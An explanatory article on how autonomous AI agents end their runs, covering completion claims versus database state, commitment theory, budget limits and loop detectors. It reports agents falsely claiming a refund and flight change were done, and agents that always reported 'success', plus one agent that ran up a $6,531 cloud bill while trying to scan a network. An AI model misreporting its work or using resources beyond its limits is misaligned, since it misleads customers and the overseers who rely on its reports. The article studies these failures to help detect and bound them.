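# When autonomous AI agents stop, and how to check that the task was done

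## What does it mean for an agent to stop, and for its task to be done?

An autonomous AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, reading the results, and calling more tools. A tool can be anything a program can operate, such as a search engine, a file system, a payment service, or an airline's reservation system. Companies use agents to write software, do research, and handle customer requests, often with nobody watching each step. Something has to end the agent's work, and somebody has to check whether the task is done. These two problems are linked because in many designs the agent decides when it has finished, and it can be wrong.

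### The agent loop

Around the model sits ordinary software, the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from January 2026, describes the harness as the part that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. One attempt at one task is a run, and most runs have the same shape:

1. The harness assembles the context, which is everything the model will read: its instructions, the user's request, a list of tools, and the record of the run so far.
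2. The model outputs text. The text either contains a tool call (the name of a tool and the values to give it) or it does not.
3. If there is a call, the harness executes it against the outside system and collects the result.
4. The harness appends the call and the result to the context and goes back to the first step.

Suppose a customer asks an airline's support agent for a different flight and a refund of $686. On the first pass, the model outputs a call that looks up the reservation, and the harness appends the booking details. On later passes, the model outputs calls that search for seats, change the flight and request the refund. Then it outputs a message to the customer with no call in it, so the harness has nothing to execute and the loop ends. Throughout, the model has no direct access to the reservation system and receives only the text that the harness appends.

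*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a loop of this kind from bisheng, a public software project. The code calls the model again as long as the model's last reply ended in a tool call. When that call is a web search, the code adds two messages to the history and sends the longer history back to the model. The loop ends only when the model replies without a tool call. The code sets no bound (a limit on passes or time that applies whatever the model outputs).

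A run can be ended by the model, the harness, the environment or a person. The model ends it by replying without a tool call, or by calling a tool that exists to close the task. The harness ends it when the run reaches a limit. For example, OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, raises an error once a run passes its maximum number of turns. The environment, meaning the outside systems, ends a run when the reservation service crashes and the harness can't continue. A person can end a run by closing the chat or refusing to approve the refund.

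A run normally ends with a statement about the task only when the model chooses to stop. If a harness cuts the run off at its thirtieth turn, the cut-off doesn't show whether the task was done. An agent asked to issue a refund may have issued it on the twenty-ninth turn or never started.

### Message, transcript and database

An agent usually ends its run with a message saying that the task is done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that reported that a flight had been changed and $686 was on its way, when the airline's database had no record of either.

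A completion claim is an agent's message that its task is done. The transcript is the full record of the run, including every message, tool call and tool result. The environment state is whatever the outside systems hold, such as the records in a database. Anthropic uses the word "outcome" only for "the final state in the environment" when the run ends. In its example, a booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

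A transcript is better evidence than an agent's closing message, but it doesn't always show the outcome. If the agent says it issued a refund, the transcript may show that it never called the refund tool, or that the call returned an error. But the tool might also return "accepted" because the payment service queued the request, and the service might reject it a minute later. The transcript would then match the agent's message even though the customer never got the refund.

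So "done" has to refer to a condition on the environment state, which someone has to write down. For a refund case, Anthropic sketches a check that the support ticket is marked "resolved" and the refund "processed". For the flight, the reservation must list the new flight, and the airline's records must include a refund of $686 to the right card. The money can take days to reach the card, by which time the run is over, so "done" here can only mean that the airline has issued the refund, not that the customer has received it.

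### Claimed or not, done or not

Crossing the claim with the outcome gives four cases, and they differ a great deal in what they cost.

| | Database holds the new flight and the refund | Database lacks one or both |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent claims completion** | True success. The only cost is that of the run. | False success. The customer stops chasing the money and the airline does not know that anything is wrong. |
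| **Agent does not claim completion** | Unreported success. The agent or a member of staff may do the work again and refund $686 twice. | Open failure. The customer waits and someone else has to take over, but the case stays visible. |

False success is the most harmful outcome. A crash, a refusal or a handover to a human leaves a trace that somebody can act on, whereas a false success, as Advani puts it, "propagates silently". The customer thinks the problem is fixed, but the refund is never issued, and nobody notices until the damage turns up somewhere else. False successes made up nearly half of the failed runs in the airline and retail tasks that Advani examined.

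The bottom right cell mixes two behaviours. Some agents state that they could not do the task, which Advani calls honest failure. Others stop without saying so. Advani also examined 8,190 runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps for email, payments and shopping, where an agent closes a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a supervisor's database. In 3,120 of those runs the agent wrote neither. A reader of that database would know the task was unfinished, but not whether the agent had judged it impossible or had been unable to continue.

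A clear claim can also be worthless as evidence. In two of the four AppWorld designs, agents wrote a status in 2,602 runs, and it was always "success", whatever the outcome. For those designs, the status shows that the run ended but not whether the task was done.

Some real runs don't fit neatly into the table. Advani sorted closing messages by whether their wording matched a pattern for claiming success or one for admitting failure. In 361 of 1,730 failed customer-service runs, the message matched both patterns or neither. The outcome can also be partial, as when the flight is changed but the refund is missing. Anthropic recommends giving such a run partial credit when scoring an agent, which is sensible for measuring progress. But a customer who was told that everything is settled has still been misinformed, so the table counts the task as done only when both the flight change and the refund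 have gone through.

Unreported successes, in which an agent finishes the task without saying so, are the least studied. Advani's analysis counts every run with a correct final state as a success, whether or not the agent claimed to have finished, so it doesn't estimate how often unreported successes occur.

### Too early and too late

An agent stops too early if it leaves work undone that it could have done, and too late if it continues after the task is done or has become hopeless. Whether it stops at the right time is separate from whether it reports the outcome truthfully. If the fare rules forbid any refund, an agent that stops after reading them has stopped at the right time, even if it then tells the customer that the money is coming. An agent that truthfully reports success can still stop too late, for example if the refund goes through on the sixth pass and the agent re-reads the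 reservation for twenty more passes. An agent that honestly reports failure may have stopped at the right time or too early, depending on whether the airline would have allowed the refund.

The costs of stopping too late are easier to see on a bill than those of stopping too early. Hou and colleagues list model and tool charges, occupied servers, a context that grows with each pass, and repeated side effects in outside systems. For an airline, the repeated side effects are the worst of these, because a second refund costs far more than a wasted model call. Rules that reduce one error tend to increase the other. A harness that sends the agent back to work every time it tries to stop will catch some premature endings, but it will also make agents repeat work they have already finished.

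### When may an agent drop a goal?

Researchers worked on this trade-off decades before language models could call tools. *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) tries to specify when an artificial agent may give up a goal. It illustrates the problem with a story about a household robot called Willie, which Payne (2017) quotes at length in *Beliefs, Desires and Intentions*, a set of university lecture slides. The owner asks for a beer, and Willie agrees but then decides to do something else. The manufacturer makes the robot more committed, and Willie then brings a beer even after the owner says "never mind". After another repair, Willie fetches the last bottle and smashes it in front of the owner. Willie was designed to drop a commitment once it was fulfilled or impossible, and smashing the bottle made this one impossible. An airline agent that cancelled the whole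 reservation would likewise have made the flight change impossible.

Cohen and Levesque's central notion is the persistent goal. In the notation that Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, use for it, an agent x has a persistent goal p when all of the following hold:

- CHOOSE(x, LATER p): x has chosen a future in which p, false at present, becomes true.
- BEL(x, ¬p): x believes that p is not yet true.
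- BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬CHOOSE(x, LATER p)): before x abandons that choice, x comes to believe either that p is true or that p never will be. (The box means "always".)

Let p be "the reservation carries the new flight and the refund exists". The third condition then forbids the agent from stopping because the conversation has grown long or another customer is waiting. But it does not make the agent stop when the customer says "never mind". To handle that case, Cohen and Levesque let an agent's goal depend on another belief, such as that the customer still wants the change. The agent drops the goal when it no longer holds that belief.

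Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treated intention as a separate attitude alongside belief and desire (hence BDI). They defined three kinds of commitment, which differ only in what releases the agent from the commitment. In the table, ◇p means that p eventually becomes true, and "optional" means that p does so on at least one possible future path.

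| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(p) | Keeps trying even after reading that the fare rules forbid refunds |
| Single-minded | BEL(p) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇p) | Gives up on reading the fare rules |
| Open-minded | BEL(p) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇p) | Gives up on reading the fare rules, or when the customer's change of mind removes the goal |

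The open-minded agent also gives up when faced with the fare rules, because in this logic an agent cannot hold a goal that it believes is unachievable.

### The gap between belief and fact

Every release condition in that table concerns the agent's beliefs or goals, and none concerns the database. Rao and Georgeff were aware of this, and they proved two theorems rather than one.

According to the first theorem, a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has achieved its intended outcome, p. Such an agent either eventually believes p or keeps the intention for ever, and a separate axiom rules out keeping an intention for ever. The proof doesn't require p to be true, or the agent to have done anything to bring it about. In design terms, a system that requires an agent to stop, and accepts success as the only reason for stopping, will get reports of success. The two AppWorld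 designs whose agents never wrote "fail" resemble this, though Advani did not test why the agents behaved that way.

The second theorem concludes that the agent actually achieves its goal, not just that it believes it has. It holds under the same conditions as the first theorem, plus one more axiom, BEL(p) ⊃ p, which means that whatever the agent believes is true. Rao and Georgeff, following Cohen and Levesque, call an agent that satisfies this axiom competent. They admit that the axiom is hard for real agents to satisfy, since it covers beliefs about the future.

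Creel and colleagues describe a criticism by the computer scientist Munindar Singh that shows how heavily Cohen and Levesque's version relies on the agent's competence. If an agent has a persistent goal for something wildly improbable, is competent about it, and does not come to believe it impossible before dropping the goal, the theory implies that the goal will be achieved, even if the agent never acts. Creel and colleagues repair this by assuming that agents do not put off acting forever. Even then, the theory guarantees the result only if the agent correctly believes that it is carrying out its intention.

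One of Rao and Georgeff's axioms fits tool-calling agents well. Under this axiom, an agent is always aware of having done a basic action, but "done" covers both "succeeded" and "failed", and the axiom does not require the agent to know which. After the flight agent calls the refund tool, for example, its context contains the call, but whether the call took effect depends on the state of another system.

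The control loop in Payne's slides has the same limitation. Its tests for stopping are succeeded(I, B) and impossible(I, B), where I is the intention and B is the agent's current set of beliefs, so the world affects these tests only through the observations that update B. A language model has no explicit list B, and the nearest equivalent is its context together with whatever it infers from it. If the context contains "accepted" but no later check of the refund record, the agent may wrongly conclude that it has succeeded and stop. It may also abandon a refund that the airline would have paid, because the model treats a timeout as a refusal.

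Rao and Georgeff also suggest a much weaker form of competence, which requires only that beliefs about the present be true. In the flight example, the agent must be right about which flight is on the reservation and whether the refund is in the books when it stops. The agent or its harness can look up both after the last change and before telling the customer anything.

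## How do limits on steps, tokens, time and money end a run, and why do some runs escape them?

Limits on steps, tokens, time or money still work when the model's own judgement has failed. Developers often have to set these limits themselves. In the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on Anthropic's Claude models, a run with no limits continues until the model replies without calling a tool. Anthropic considers this fine for well-defined tasks but warns that an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time. It recommends a spending limit as a default for agents in live services.

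A limit may not stop a run in time. The run can go well over the limit between two checks, and part of the program can repeat where the limit doesn't apply.

### What the limits count

Dreadnode, which makes another toolkit for building agents, offers all four kinds of limit. The examples in its guide stop an agent after 50 model calls, 100,000 tokens, $5 or 600 seconds. Developers can combine limits so that the first one reached ends the run.

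Unlike a second or a dollar, a step means different things in different toolkits. Anthropic's SDK counts turns, where a turn is one model reply plus the execution of any tool calls in it. Its documentation describes an agent that fixes failing software tests in four turns. The agent runs the tests in the first turn, reads the relevant files in the second, edits the code and reruns the tests in the third, and writes a closing message in the fourth. A limit of two turns would end the run before the edit. A limit of three would end it after the repair, but with an error instead of the closing message. Someone who saw only the error might assume the repair had failed and pay to run it again.

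LangGraph, a toolkit for building an agent as a graph of connected nodes, counts super-steps instead. Each super-step runs every node that is ready, and a single node can execute several tool calls at once. The JavaScript documentation from LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, gives a default limit of 25 super-steps, and a run that exceeds the limit ends with an error.

Developers find this unit hard to predict. On LangChain's user forum, nirgi, in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, described a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without reaching a limit of 50. Another user worked out the reason from the source code. Each model call takes one super-step, and so does each round of tool calls, however many calls the round contains. The run had therefore used only about 33 to 35. Hooks, which are extra functions that a developer attaches to the loop, can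 also take a super-step each. If L is the limit, b the number of such hooks that run around every model call, and e the number that run once at the start or end, the number of model calls N is at most

N ≤ (L − e) / (b + 2).

With a limit of 50 and no hooks, the agent can make 25 model calls. Adding one hook of each kind reduces that to 16. A developer who adds hooks just for logging can therefore cut the maximum number of model calls by about a third without changing the limit.

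The number of calls is also a poor guide to how much they cost. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that 83 calls to the model had cost more than £400 in a day, or almost £5 each. The user blamed a fault in which the model kept requesting a tool that had already worked, in some cases for 37 hours. This is one customer's account, and Google's staff were still asking for the code. But if the figures are right, the calls would not have reached a limit of 100 a day.

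### Why later steps cost more

Each model call reads the whole transcript again. Suppose the instructions, tool list and request take up 4,000 tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and charge for text), and each step adds 1,500 more. Step k then reads 4,000 + 1,500(k − 1) tokens, and a run of n steps reads

4,000n + 1,500 × n(n − 1)/2.

For 20 steps this comes to 365,000 input tokens, and for 100 steps to 7,825,000. Five times the steps takes about 21 times the tokens, because the second term grows with the square of n.

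Caching lowers the price because the provider keeps the processed form of text that hasn't changed since the last call and charges less to reuse it. Anthropic's SDK uses caching automatically. In the 100-step run, 98% of the input is text the model has already read. The table assumes, for illustration, a price of $3 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones. It leaves out the cost of output and any charge for storing the cache.

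| | 20 steps | 100 steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 365,000 | 7,825,000 | 21 |
| Tokens read for the first time | 32,500 | 152,500 | 5 |
| Cost without caching | $1.10 | $23.48 | 21 |
| Cost with caching | $0.20 | $2.76 | 14 |

Caching cuts the cost of the long run by almost 90%, but it still costs 14 times as much as the short run, because cheaper tokens shrink the square term but don't remove it.

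The same arithmetic applies to a limit on total tokens. In this example, a limit of one million tokens allows 34 steps, and a limit of two million allows only 49. Doubling the budget of an agent that is halfway through its work may therefore still leave it well short of the end.

Compressing the transcript slows the growth. When the transcript nears the limit of what the model can read at once, Anthropic's SDK replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, which could include an instruction about when to stop.

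### Money spent between checks

A harness can calculate the price of a model reply only after the reply arrives, because the provider sends the token count with it. In Anthropic's SDK, the reply that reaches the spending limit therefore still completes and counts towards the total. A run can exceed its limit by the cost of that reply, plus whatever its subagents (agents it has started) spend before they stop. The excess can grow as the run continues, because later calls can read more tokens. In the example above, the first call reads 4,000 tokens and the hundredth reads 152,500.

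Time limits have a similar weakness. The forum reply to nirgi includes a 30-second deadline, which is checked before each model call. If a tool hangs for ten minutes after the check, the run lasts at least ten minutes. OpenAI's Agents SDK lets developers set a timeout for an individual tool, which limits the wait inside a step.

Some companies put the spending limit outside the harness, in a gateway, which is a server that passes requests from agents to model providers. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a gateway that can limit each session to, say, 25 model calls or $5. The gateway adds the cost of each successful call to the session's total, then checks the total against the limit before the next call. This gateway can overshoot too, and its sample error message shows spending of $5.0032 against a limit of $5. The gateway can track a session only if the agent labels each call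 with the same identifier, so LiteLLM lets operators reject unlabelled calls.

Once a session is over its limit, the gateway returns error 429, "Too Many Requests", for each further request. This stops the agent from reaching the model, but the run ends only if the harness treats the error as final. Many programs respond to a 429 by waiting and trying again. LiteLLM's counters expire after an hour by default, so a harness that kept retrying until then could spend another $5.

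### What is left when a limit fires

When an agent reaches its turn limit, OpenAI's SDK raises an exception, which halts the program unless the developer has written code to handle it. This can make finished work hard to recover. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reported being unable to retrieve the agent's final output or its last tool result, though some of the work seemed complete. When the user tried one more round of tool calls, the SDK raised the same exception.

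The SDK's documentation, OpenAI's *Running agents*, shows how developers can avoid the exception by supplying a function that returns a prepared answer when the run reaches the limit, such as "I couldn't finish within the turn limit." This is better than a crash, but because the developer wrote the answer before the run began, it wouldn't tell a customer waiting for a refund what had happened to the refund.

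A run can end more usefully if some of its budget is kept in reserve. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* shows a graph that tracks how many steps remain and returns its results before the limit causes an error. A developer could use the same counter to save the last model call for a summary of what the agent has and hasn't finished. The summary would still need checking, like any other claim by the model.

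A harness can also pause a run and save the agent's work. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates this on Anthropic's hosted agent service. Avilla asked an agent to research a software market and write a report, with a deliberately low spending limit of $0.10. The service paused the session after 11 tool calls, at $0.12. Spending had passed the limit because the service checks it only between requests to the model. The agent's files and conversation were intact, so when Avilla raised the limit to $5, the agent continued from where it had stopped and finished at $1.83.

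OpenAI's developer guide *Running agents* instead lists turn limits among failures, and uses "pause" only for cases such as a person being asked to approve an action. The distinction matters because a failed run may have to start again. This is risky for an agent that books flights, since the first attempt may already have changed something.

When a run pauses at a limit, somebody has to decide whether to raise it, but reaching the limit reveals little about the agent's progress. Avilla's agent had written no message when it paused, so the only guide to its progress was a list of searches. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* page says that an agent that reaches the limit has often entered an infinite loop, but that complex graphs can also reach the default limit in normal use. It suggests a higher limit for complex graphs, and its sample code sets 1,000. At two super-steps per model call,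 that would allow 500 calls. If the transcript grew as in the example above and nothing compressed it, the model would read 189 million tokens over those calls, which would cost $567 without caching.

### Loops without an effective bound

Limits help only if they apply to the part of the program that repeats. Hou and colleagues studied programs where they do not. They call this problem an infinite agentic loop and define it as a failure in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers costly or state-growing actions "without an effective stopping bound". A feedback path is a chain of operations in which the result of one pass feeds the next. State grows when each pass adds something that later passes keep, such as messages in a transcript.

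Such a loop is called "infinite" because nothing in the program guarantees that it will end, though it may well do so. In the bisheng project, the loop continues as long as the model requests web searches, so the model's output controls the exit. Hou and colleagues do not count such an exit as a bound. They are equally wary of exits that depend on a tool's result, an error or a remote system.

IAL-Scan, a program built to find these loops, analyses an agent's source code without running it. It first records which parts of the code call a model or a tool, what decides whether a loop repeats, which data grows, and where the limits and exits are.

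Many agents have no visible loop in their own code, because the framework supplies it. A LangGraph developer, for example, may declare that the "model" and "tools" nodes each lead to the other, and the framework then jumps between them at run time. IAL-Scan has rules for eight frameworks that turn such declarations into explicit connections. The rules also cover agents that hand tasks to other agents or serve as tools for them.

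IAL-Scan joins all of this into a directed graph and searches it for cycles by finding strongly connected components, groups of nodes where every node can be reached from every other. It leaves the exits and limits out of this search because they describe how repetition might stop and aren't part of the repetition itself. In bisheng, the search finds a path from the loop to the model call, then to the growing message history, and back to the loop.

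IAL-Scan then checks whether each cycle has an effective bound that covers the whole repeated path. A limit somewhere nearby is not enough. For example, an agent might have ten turns to write a draft, which a second model grades and can send back. The count of turns restarts with each new draft, and nothing limits the number of drafts. Hou and colleagues use this arrangement, a limit on an inner agent under an unlimited outer cycle, as their example of a bound that fails to cover its path.

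LangGraph's limit counts super-steps, so if a developer writes an ordinary loop inside one node, the model can run many times without increasing the count. In Anthropic's SDK, if a user's message is still queued when the agent reaches its turn limit, the SDK starts a new turn for that message and counts from zero again. The spending total carries over between messages, so a program that sends messages automatically needs a spending limit as well as a turn limit.

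### What the search found

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public Python projects that use agents, excluding tutorials and the frameworks themselves. It found 340 candidate cycles in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 then discarded those that looked harmless, leaving 74 reports. Two of the researchers read the code behind each one and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, so 92% of the reports were correct.

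| What repeats without an effective bound | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected output | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between several agents | 14 | 13 |
| A cycle in a workflow | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Starting, delegating to or evaluating an agent | 5 | 4 |

The most common pattern, an unlimited retry, appears in a project called LiteRAG. Its planner requests a plan from a model and repeats the request until it gets a usable one. If the program can't parse the reply, it discards the error and tries again. If it can parse the plan but rejects it, it marks the attempt as unsuccessful and also tries again. The code doesn't count the attempts, so a model that keeps returning badly formatted plans will keep costing money.

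NVIDIA's sample customer-service assistant contains a similar loop. When the model returns neither a tool call nor any usable text, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calls the model again, so each retry sends a longer conversation. The loop runs inside a single function that returns only when the model gives a usable reply. If a developer ran that function as one node of a LangGraph graph, the limit on super-steps would not interrupt it.

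In both projects, the loop could arise while the code was handling an error. An ordinary test in which the model behaves well would probably never reveal it, which is a good reason to analyse the code. But the researchers confirmed the failures by reading the code, and a loop that could run forever in theory may never do so in practice. The study shows that these projects lack protection, but not how often that costs anyone money.

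All six mistaken reports involved real cycles with limits that IAL-Scan did not detect. In one case, the framework stopped the agent after three rounds by default. In another, the limit was a counter outside the loop. A person reviewing code could easily miss these limits too.

Hou and colleagues removed the parts of IAL-Scan one at a time to measure how much each contributes. Without the framework rules, reports rose from 74 to 276, but only 61 were real failures. Without the check for bound coverage, IAL-Scan found 60 real failures instead of 68. This is weak evidence that the coverage check helps, because three runs of the complete system found 68, 64 and 60. The output of the language model that filters the candidates varies between runs, and this alone could explain the drop.

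The search also missed an unknown number of loops. Hou and colleagues checked code with a coding agent and by prompting a language model directly, then reviewed the alerts these two methods raised that IAL-Scan had not. They confirmed seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed. But they checked only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, and did not look for missed loops in the other 6,285. The 47 affected projects, 0.7% of the total, are therefore a minimum. IAL-Scan also covers only Python and eight frameworks.

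The study also leaves out what Hou and colleagues call "purely semantic no-progress behavior". If an agent has a limit of 500 turns and spends 480 of them re-reading the same reservation, it does not count as an infinite agentic loop, because the limit would still end the run. Detecting this waste requires software that compares the agent's actions during the run.

For the loops they studied, Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks set a default limit wherever a cycle can form, and apply that limit to the whole path when one agent calls another. They advise developers to limit the number of turns in every run, set a maximum number of retries and a timeout, and restrict the size of the message history.

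### Bills that the limits did not stop

Spending can also escape control when limits cover each session but not the total across sessions. In *400 Million Tokens Burned Overnight*, a developer describes a group of agents that kept starting new sessions. Each session stayed within its own token limit, but even a short greeting loaded tens of thousands of tokens of instructions, and the loop could open any number of sessions. Slowing the requests down didn't help, because a slow loop still spends money. Avilla notes that Anthropic's session budgets likewise apply to one session, not to a company's total spending or a day's traffic, so an operator also needs limits on those totals.

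The best-known story about a runaway agent is less reliable. In it, four agents passed work back and forth until they had cost $47,000. PolicyLayer, a company that keeps a database of such incidents, notes that the first-person versions appear to come from one original author. The story also gives a running time of 264 hours, or 11 days, yet lists rising weekly bills for four weeks before the shutdown.

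A better-documented bill came from an agent's use of tools. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* describes an agent that, in May 2026, tried to join a hobbyist computer network to scan it. Its operator shut it down after 24 hours and received a $6,531.30 bill for rented machines from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. A token limit would have missed nearly all of this cost, as would a budget like the one Avilla describes, which counts only the cost of the model. The operator needed a limit on what the agent could rent.

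Billing alerts tend to arrive too late to replace such a limit. AWS logs a request to start a machine within minutes, but the cost appears in its billing data about a day later (InfoQ, 2026). An operator who watches the log rather than waiting for the bill can stop the agent while it is still starting machines.

An alert can also fail to prevent a large bill for the model itself. Speed (2026), in *Bedrock and a hard place*, reported that a customer using Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, ran up charges of $30,141.33 in April 2026 even though AWS's alerts for unusual spending were on. In August, AWS (2026) extended those alerts to other companies' models on Bedrock, but the alerts still don't stop the spending.

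The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* reports that a few groups at Amazon also overspent on AI. Amazon's engineers are now building automatic limits to stop a project from overspending before the bill arrives.

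## How can software detect that an agent is repeating itself?

A limit on turns or money stops a repeating agent only when the agent reaches it. A loop detector is code in the harness that compares the agent's recent steps and intervenes sooner. Detecting loops is difficult because agents also repeat steps in useful work, such as when they rerun tests, check on slow jobs or make the same edit in fifty files.

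### Why a repeated step is not proof of a loop

In some programs, a single repetition proves that the program will never finish. For example, a program might store one digit and, at each step, add 3 and keep only the last digit of the sum. Starting from 0, it goes through 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4 and 7, then returns to 0. It will repeat the same sequence forever, because each digit depends only on the one before it.

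The same argument applies to any deterministic system, meaning one whose present state fixes its next state. If f is the rule that gives the next state, and the states at steps i and j are equal, then

s(i+1) = f(s(i)) = f(s(j)) = s(j+1),

and the two sequences match from then on. If the system has n possible states, a repeat must occur within n steps.

An agent doesn't meet these conditions. Its state includes its transcript, which keeps growing. After the agent reads the same file five times, the transcript contains five copies of the file, and the model has not read that transcript before. Models also usually sample their output, picking each word at random according to calculated probabilities, so the same transcript can lead to different actions. The user who reported 37-hour loops in *Gemini 2.5 Pro* added that the same prompt finished within seconds when run again a few minutes later.

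A repeated step suggests that an agent is stuck but doesn't prove it. Suppose that after each step, the agent takes the same step again with a fixed probability p. If p is 0.5, the agent reaches five identical steps in a row 6% of the time, and then repeats the step only once more on average. If p is 0.9, it reaches five in a row 66% of the time, and then averages nine more repeats. Stopping the second agent at that point saves a lot of money, while stopping the first saves almost nothing and may interrupt useful work. The detector can use only the steps themselves, and developers don't know p when they choose how many repeats should trigger it.

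When a harness compresses an overlong transcript, the summary may leave out what the agent has already tried, and the agent may then try it again. *Tool-loop detection*, a page in the documentation for the open-source agent OpenClaw, describes a guard against this. After compression, the harness checks the next three tool calls and ends the run if all three are identical and return identical results.

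### What counts as the same step

To compare steps, a detector reduces each one to a signature. *DeLoop* (2026), a paper on loops in long tasks, defines the signature of step t as

x(t) = (κ(a(t)), o(t)),

where a(t) is the tool call, o(t) is the result, and κ is a function that rewrites calls in a standard form so that differences in formatting don't count. Step t is a repeat if its signature equals that of any earlier step. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server three times without marking the server it found, so all three searches return the same coordinates. The second and third searches are repeats.

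Rewriting the call matters because models don't always format it the same way. Crush, a coding agent that runs in the terminal, skips this step. Its detector, added by huaiyuWangh in *fix: detect and stop tool call infinite loops*, computes a fingerprint from the exact text of the tool's name, input and result, so the fingerprint changes if the model writes the same two arguments in a different order. *Doom Loop Detection*, a guide from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many providers' models, describes a detector that ignores such reordering. Developers can also define what counts as a repeat for each tool, for example by telling the detector to ignore capitalization in web searches.

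A detector also needs to clean results by removing details that change with every call. If the airline's agent issued the same $686 refund repeatedly and each call returned a new confirmation number, a detector that compared raw results would find no repeats. OpenClaw removes message numbers and timestamps from the results of sent messages before comparing them, and it ignores a command's duration and process number.

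A signature can also include too much. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector*, the documentation for a coding agent's detector, lists the tool's name, the content of the action and the agent's "thought" among the things compared. If the detector works as described, it would miss an agent that repeats the same call but words its explanation differently each time.

Some detectors leave the result out of the signature, which causes trouble with polling, where an agent repeatedly checks whether a slow job has finished. Every check is the same call, and only the result can change. An agent waiting for a refund might read "pending" twice and then "done". The third check differs from the first two only if the signature includes the result. Otherwise, a harness that blocks a third identical call would prevent the agent from learning that the refund had gone through.

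Including the result in the comparison solves only part of the problem, because a second "pending" from a status check still counts as a repeat. It tells the agent that time has passed and the job is still running, even though it adds no new information by the definition in *DeLoop*. OpenRouter's detector, which compares only inputs, lets developers exempt a status-checking tool. OpenClaw has a separate rule for polling. The tests in *feat: add configurable tool loop detection*, the change that introduced OpenClaw's detector, require the harness to block polling when the output stays the same for long enough and to allow it when the output changes.

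OpenClaw also uses two signatures for ordinary tools. It issues a warning when a call is repeated, but blocks the call only if the results are also identical. This is sensible because an unnecessary warning does little harm, whereas blocking a call by mistake can stop the task.

### Rules for counting repeats

The simplest rule counts consecutive identical calls. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, needs to store only the last call and a running count, which resets when the model makes a different call. The source code of koda-core, the library behind the coding agent Koda, gives Gemini CLI's threshold as five and uses the same number.

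Other detectors count repeats within a sliding window of recent steps, so an unrelated call in between doesn't reset the count. Crush stops a run when one signature appears more than five times in the last ten steps. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a much stricter detector in OpenDev. It reacts when the same tool name and arguments appear three times in the last 20 calls, regardless of their results.

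A third kind of rule looks for a repeated pattern of different steps. OpenHands and OpenClaw check for two steps that alternate. *CANDID* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer through screenshots and clicks, describes a detector that adds the model's proposed action to a list of recent actions and checks whether the end of the list repeats a pattern of two, three or four actions.

Three short traces show how these rules differ. In the first, an agent reads the same file five times and gets the same text each time. In the second, it checks a job four times and receives "pending" three times, then "done". In the third, it alternates between steps A and B for ten steps, and each step returns the same result every time. The table applies each project's default thresholds, as published in 2026, to these traces, assuming one tool call per step and no other differences between repeated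 steps.

| Detector | Rule | Five identical reads | Polling | A and B alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Same call 5 times in a row | Alarm at step 5 | No alarm | No alarm |
| Crush | Same call and result more than 5 times in 10 steps | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| OpenDev | Same call 3 times in 20 calls | Alarm at step 3 | False alarm at step 3 | Alarm at step 5 |
| OpenHands | Same call and result 4 times; alternation for 6 "cycles" | Alarm at step 4 | No alarm | Alarm at step 6 if a cycle is one step; none if it is a pair |
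| OpenClaw, if switched on | Warning at 10 repeats, block at 20 | No alarm | No alarm | A warning at most |

Crush doesn't flag the five reads because its threshold requires a sixth occurrence and the code doesn't check anything until the run has ten steps. An agent that repeats itself from the start therefore takes ten identical steps before Crush stops it.

Only OpenDev raises a false alarm during polling, but the other results depend on how quickly the job finishes. If the job returned "pending" once more, OpenHands would raise an alarm after the fourth check, even though its signature includes the result. Gemini CLI would raise one at the fifth, just as the agent was about to read "done". OpenDev's rule also affects ordinary programming. If an agent runs the same tests after each of three edits, the third run sets off the alarm even if every run gave a different result.

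The consecutive rule does not detect the alternating trace because no call follows itself. Crush's rule does not detect it either, however long the trace is, because any ten consecutive steps contain exactly five As and five Bs, and the rule requires more than five occurrences. Crush's own tests include this trace and pass only if the rule raises no alarm.

The same arithmetic gives the limit of any windowed rule. Suppose the rule needs r identical signatures within W steps, and the agent cycles through k different steps. The first and last of the r matching steps are (r − 1)k steps apart, so the rule can catch the cycle only if

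(r − 1)k + 1 ≤ W.

Crush checks for six occurrences of a step in a window of 10 (r = 6, W = 10), so it can only catch an agent repeating a single step (k = 1). A window of 11 would have been enough to catch alternation between two steps. OpenDev checks for three occurrences in a window of 20 (r = 3, W = 20), so it can catch cycles of up to nine steps. The low threshold and long window that let it catch longer cycles also make it flag the test runs.

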